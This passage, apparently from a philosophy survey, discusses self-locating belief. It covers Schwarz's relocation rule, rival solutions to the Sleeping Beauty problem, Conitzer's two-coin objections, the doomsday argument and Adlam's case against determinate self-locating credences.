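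Schwarz answers the worry about lost credences by saying that the rule governs a process, the way one state of mind should develop into the next, and that this process can go well or badly whether or not the person can look back at where it began. He thinks those who raise the worry mistake what the rule is for, because they imagine a person at the later time who has to choose what to believe and looks for her old credences to use as a starting point. He describes a creature made of one-second slices from the lives of many different rational people, joined in random order. Each slice is coherent by itself, but nobody would call the whole creature rational.

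This shows that rationality requires some connection between one moment and the next, but not that the connection has to be Schwarz's rule. If you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out, you should believe that one apple is left. Schwarz says this is because you should have kept the information that two went in. His opponents can say that you should believe it only if you remember the two apples, and that, in Timothy Williamson's words, "Forgetting is not irrational". Schwarz replies that an ideally rational person would never forget, just as she would never need to work through a mathematical problem. He accepts that forgetting can be rational for people with limited memories, and that the right rule for them may be complicated and depend on their limitations.

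## What relocation implies for Sleeping Beauty and anthropic reasoning

Forgetting is central to the Sleeping Beauty problem, the most famous puzzle about self-locating belief. On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her briefly on Monday and let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they will wake her on both days, and on Monday night they will erase every trace of the first waking, so that she wakes on Tuesday in exactly the same state as on Monday. When she wakes, not knowing the day, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

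### Thirders, halfers and double halfers

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favor Monday over Tuesday, so she should give equal credence to "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday". Suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers will wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. Her credence that an untossed fair coin will land heads should be 1/2, so she should also give equal credence to "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday". Each of the three possibilities therefore gets 1/3. This matches the frequencies, since over many runs of the experiment about a third of the wakings would be ones where the coin lands heads.

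This answer conflicts with the *Reflection Principle*, Bas van Fraassen's idea that someone who knows her future credence should adopt it now. A thirder's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday, even though she knows it will be 1/3 on Monday. Elga took the case to be a counterexample to the principle.

Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty should stay at 1/2 when she wakes, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up and so has learned nothing that bears on the coin. If she then learns that it is Monday, she can rule out "tails and Tuesday", and her credence in heads rises to 2/3. This rise is hard to accept, because the researchers may not have tossed the coin yet. It also exposes her to a simple Dutch book. On Sunday she would pay 49 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands tails, and on Monday, once she knew the day, she would pay 65 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands heads. She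 would have spent $1.14 on two tickets that together always pay $1.

Double halfers, including Meacham and Bostrom (2007, *Sleeping beauty and self-location*), hold that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 throughout. Beauty wakes on Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, so on their view neither waking up nor learning that it is Monday gives her reason to change that credence. Bostrom admits that this appears to violate conditionalization, but denies that it does.

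### Three ways to move the credence in tails

A relocation rule moves Beauty's Sunday credences to her next position. Her 1/2 credence in heads goes to Monday. Where her 1/2 credence in tails should go depends on whether Tuesday's waking also counts as a successor of Sunday and, if it does, on how the two wakings share that credence.

| What happens to the credence in tails | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads after learning that it is Monday |
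|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits equally between the days | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Goes to both days in full, before rescaling | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Goes entirely to Monday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Splitting therefore gives Lewis's answer, and copying gives Elga's if Beauty rescales her credences across all the possibilities at once. Under Meacham's 2010 rule, which rescales within each world, the two tails wakings share a credence of 1/2, as they do under splitting.

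When a double halfer who starts from the even split learns that it is Monday, she moves the 1/4 in "tails and Tuesday" to "tails and Monday" instead of dropping it. This is imaging within the tails world. A believer who conditionalizes after relocating cannot reach the same result from an even split.

Moving everything to Monday is the most literal reading of the rule, since Monday's waking is the next thing to happen after Sunday. But it makes Beauty certain that it is Monday, and if the coin landed tails, she will wake on Tuesday in the same state and be wrong. Schwarz noted in 2015 that the rule requires her to be certain of Monday on Monday and of Tuesday on Tuesday, which the memory erasure makes impossible. He left the problem open then, but added that the second-order version of his rule, which links her present credences to her present beliefs about her earlier ones, supports 1/3.

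### Tails as fission

In *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, Schwarz proposes treating tails as *epistemic fission*. If the coin lands tails, the researchers will reset Beauty on Tuesday to the beliefs she formed between Sunday and Monday. In that sense her Sunday state has two successors, even though she remains one person. She is like the traveler whom the machine copies onto two moons, except that the coin decides whether there will be a second successor.

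The argument for this treatment appears in Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, a paper in the journal *Noûs*. He judges a way of updating by how accurate Beauty can expect the resulting beliefs to be, and counts her accuracy on Tuesday as well as on Monday. Let x be her credence in heads on waking. If she averages her errors over the two tails wakings, her expected inaccuracy about the coin is

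1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/4 × x² + 1/4 × x²

which is smallest when x is 1/2. If she adds the errors up instead, it is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x² + 1/2 × x²

which is smallest when x is 1/3. Averaging therefore supports splitting, and adding supports copying.

Schwarz prefers averaging to adding because of what adding would imply in other cases. Just by sleeping, the traveler would become 2/3 confident that the machine had made a second copy. Anyone unsure about the Everett interpretation would grow steadily more confident in it, since on that interpretation people are always branching. If accuracy scores are positive, becoming many badly mistaken people would be better, as far as knowledge goes, than remaining one well-informed person. If the scores are negative, remaining one badly mistaken person would be better than becoming many well-informed ones.

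These are good reasons not to add in cases of real fission, but they are less decisive for Beauty, who wakes twice in one life. Averaging also has the awkward consequence that her best credence in heads is 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday, because a mistake about the coin that day has a weight of 1/2 if it landed heads but only 1/4 if it landed tails. A critic can fairly ask why an error on Monday should matter less because she will wake again on Tuesday.

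If the coin lands heads, nobody interferes with Beauty's memory, and she could follow the ordinary relocation rule. Schwarz argues that she still shouldn't, because what is rational cannot depend on a coin toss result she doesn't know. If it could, the best policy after heads would be to wake up certain of heads, which would be accurate only by luck. So the threat of losing information is enough to change how she should update, even if she loses none.

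In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz discusses a difficulty Kenny Easwaran raised about what Beauty should believe once the experiment is over. On the fission model, the Beauty who wakes on Monday after tails has no successor, because the researchers discard whatever she would have believed next. If Beauty drops that possibility when she wakes on Wednesday, she is left with 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so her credence in heads rises to 2/3. Almost everyone would say it should be 1/2. Schwarz accepts 2/3 for a traveler whose Monday copy really dies, since still being alive would be evidence for heads. Beauty has no such evidence, because she was bound to wake on Wednesday, so the comparison with fission fails for the last night, though it works for the first. Schwarz thinks the right answer for her is 1/2, but he isn't sure how to derive it on every theory of rational choice.

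### Evidence for 1/3, but a credence of 1/2

In the *Noûs* paper, Schwarz concedes that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. Her knowledge of the setup equally supports the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. Being awake rules out "heads and Tuesday" and leaves the other three equally supported. He still holds that her credence in heads should be 1/2, because he thinks what she believes should depend on her earlier beliefs as well as her present evidence.

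This would explain why the dispute has lasted so long. The usual argument for 1/2 is based on Sunday's credence and what has changed since, whereas most arguments for 1/3 are based on what the evidence supports on Monday morning. The division isn't perfectly neat, because some thirders, including Titelbaum and Spohn, argue from rules for changing beliefs over time. Anyone who thinks credences should match present evidence will read the concession as an admission that the thirders were right.

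A variant of the experiment shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days and erase her memory of Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, but if it lands heads, they sound a bell soon after she wakes on Tuesday. On waking, she should give each of the four combinations of coin result and day a credence of 1/4. When no bell sounds, she can rule out "heads and Tuesday", and her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Thirders say that she is now in the same position as in the original problem. Schwarz agrees that her credence should be 1/3 in the variant but denies that this carries over to the original, because in the variant she knew on Sunday that she would have two successors however the coin landed.

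The betting arguments do not settle the matter, because a thirder can lose money too. On Sunday, she would accept a deal that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. On waking on Monday, she would accept one that costs $9 on heads and pays $6 on tails. Together, the two deals lose her $1 however the coin lands. She could object that an offer made only on Monday would tell her the day. In Schwarz's version, the bookmaker therefore makes the second offer at every waking, and after tails the deal takes effect only if she accepts both times. She should then accept if she is at least 3/4 confident that after tails she would also accept at the other waking.

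### Conitzer's two coins

Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues against a common way of generalizing double halfing. Under the *Halfer Rule*, a believer drops the possible worlds that her evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest, ignoring how many positions in each world fit the evidence. In Conitzer's example, the researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, erasing her memory of Monday's waking as before. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She can't tell the coins apart.

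Suppose she sees heads. Her credence that the two coins landed the same way should surely be 1/2, since one fair coin tells her nothing about whether another matches it. But the Halfer Rule excludes only the world with two tails, leaving heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads with 1/3 each. The coins match in only one of these worlds, so her credence falls to 1/3. It would also fall to 1/3 if she saw tails, so she knows on Sunday that it will drop whatever she sees. If the researchers then tell her the day, her credence returns to 1/2 whichever day it is. She knows this in advance too, and memory loss can't explain the change, because she stays awake throughout.

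The example does not refute a relocation rule that splits credence. Each of the four worlds starts with credence 1/4, which the rule splits into 1/8 for each day. When Beauty sees heads, four positions remain: both days in heads-heads, Monday in heads-tails and Tuesday in tails-heads. These had equal credence, and the coins match in two of them, so her credence that the coins match is 1/2. Copying also gives 1/2. Conitzer reaches the same figure for halfers who treat the present waking as randomly chosen from all the wakings in the actual world.

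However, Conitzer's second example causes some trouble for splitting. The researchers now let Beauty sleep through any day whose coin landed tails. When she wakes and sees heads, the heads-heads world still has 1/8 on each day, but heads-tails and tails-heads each have a single waking with the full 1/4, so her credence that the coins match is now 1/3. A change in what would have happened on a tails day has altered her opinion on a heads day. Conitzer finds this unappealing but not fatal, and notes that thirders avoid it, since they say 1/2 in both versions. In the bell variant too, splitting makes Beauty's credence depend on how many other wakings there would have been, including ones she knows are not happening now.

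### Sampling observers and the doomsday argument

Similar choices arise in *anthropic reasoning*, which concerns what people can infer from their existence and position as observers. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you favor possible worlds in proportion to how many observers they contain.

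Both principles apply to Beauty if each waking counts as an observer. Self-sampling alone divides each world's credence among its observers, so the two tails wakings get 1/4 each, as they do under splitting. Adding self-indication multiplies each world's credence by its number of observers, which cancels the division. Each waking then gets its world's full credence of 1/2, and rescaling the three to sum to 1 gives 1/3 each, as copying does.

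A relocation rule and self-sampling don't always agree, because a relocation rule divides credence only among a believer's own successors, while self-sampling divides it equally among everyone in a world. Schwarz imagines a universe with two identical planets, in which you give credence 1/2 to being the person on each. The person on one of them is about to split in two. If you divide your credence as he recommends, you then give 1/4 to being each of the two copies and 1/2 to being the person who didn't split. Self-sampling gives 1/3 to each of the three.

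The *doomsday argument* shows what relocation leaves out. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far and that the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you reason as if you were a random sample of all people ever to live, a birth rank near 100 billion is 1,000 times as likely if the total is 200 billion. If you began with equal credence in the two totals, you should now be about 99.9% confident that humanity will end relatively soon. Under self-indication, you should have favored the larger total by 1,000 to 1 before considering your rank. The two factors cancel, so your credence in each total is 1/2.

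A relocation rule cannot choose between these results, because it needs an earlier credence to move. Beauty had one on Sunday, but nobody had credences before birth that could be moved to a place in the order of births. The argument depends on what credences a person should start with, and a relocation rule will preserve the effects of either starting point. Schwarz teaches the argument hoping to raise this question of self-locating priors, though he thinks the usual formulations have so many other problems that the question is hard to reach.

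He has suggested one link between relocation and anthropic reasoning. He finds it plausible that the acceptable ways of dividing credence among successors always match the acceptable priors over those same positions. That would help with dividing credence between two wakings in the same tails world, but not with comparing a world of 200 billion people to one of 200 trillion.

### Whether there is a right answer

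In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that nothing determines how a person should divide credence among positions in a single world. Adlam distinguishes *superficially* self-locating uncertainty from *pure* self-locating uncertainty. Someone who wakes without an alarm and is unsure of the time has the superficial kind. In each possible world she woke at one particular time, and facts about her body and her sleep are evidence of what time it was. Uncertainty is pure when all the possibilities belong to the same world, as when a man learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and wonders which of the two he is. No physical process placed "him" in one body or the other, so no fact about such a process can guide his credence.

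Adlam answers the objection that bad credences lose bets with an example in which the best bet depends on the bettors' goal. Scientists make five copies of you and assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. While the copies are in a coma, each gets food in proportion to its number. When they wake, before they can learn anything about their size, they all bet on what their own number is. If they want the most winnings in total, they should bet on 1, since two of the five will be right. But if they care about winnings in proportion to body weight, because they think more of a person is better, and the copy numbered 10 weighs more than the two numbered 1 combined, they should all bet on 10. They can use practical reason to work out how to pursue either goal, but not which goal to have. Once they have chosen a goal, it fixes the "right" credences, and there is nothing left to discover.

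Adlam makes a similar point about accuracy, that we must say for whom a set of credences is a good way to reach the truth. This bears on Schwarz's argument, which counts Beauty's Monday and Tuesday beliefs equally. Schwarz thinks it would be unreasonable for a traveler's copies to be certain, without evidence, that they were on one moon and not the other. Adlam's view permits that certainty, though Adlam warns that our intuitions here come from everyday cases of the superficial kind. The warning is fair, but being sure that you are the original among a thousand exact duplicates still looks like a mistake and not a matter of taste.

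Sleeping Beauty mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and Adlam suggests in a note that the double halfers are right about it. Suppose Beauty may assign any share q of her credence in tails to Monday. If she then conditionalized on its being Monday, her credence in heads would become 1/(1 + q), which could be anything from 1/2 to 1. Keeping heads at 1/2 prevents this arbitrary choice about the day from changing her opinion of a fair coin. But in Conitzer's first example, Beauty's credence in a match stayed at 1/2 because she divided each world's credence between Monday and Tuesday. The two shares don't have to be equal, as long as she uses the same shares in every world. If she ignores the division because it is arbitrary, she has only the possible worlds to work with, and the obvious way to rescale them is the Halfer Rule, which gives a match a credence of 1/3.
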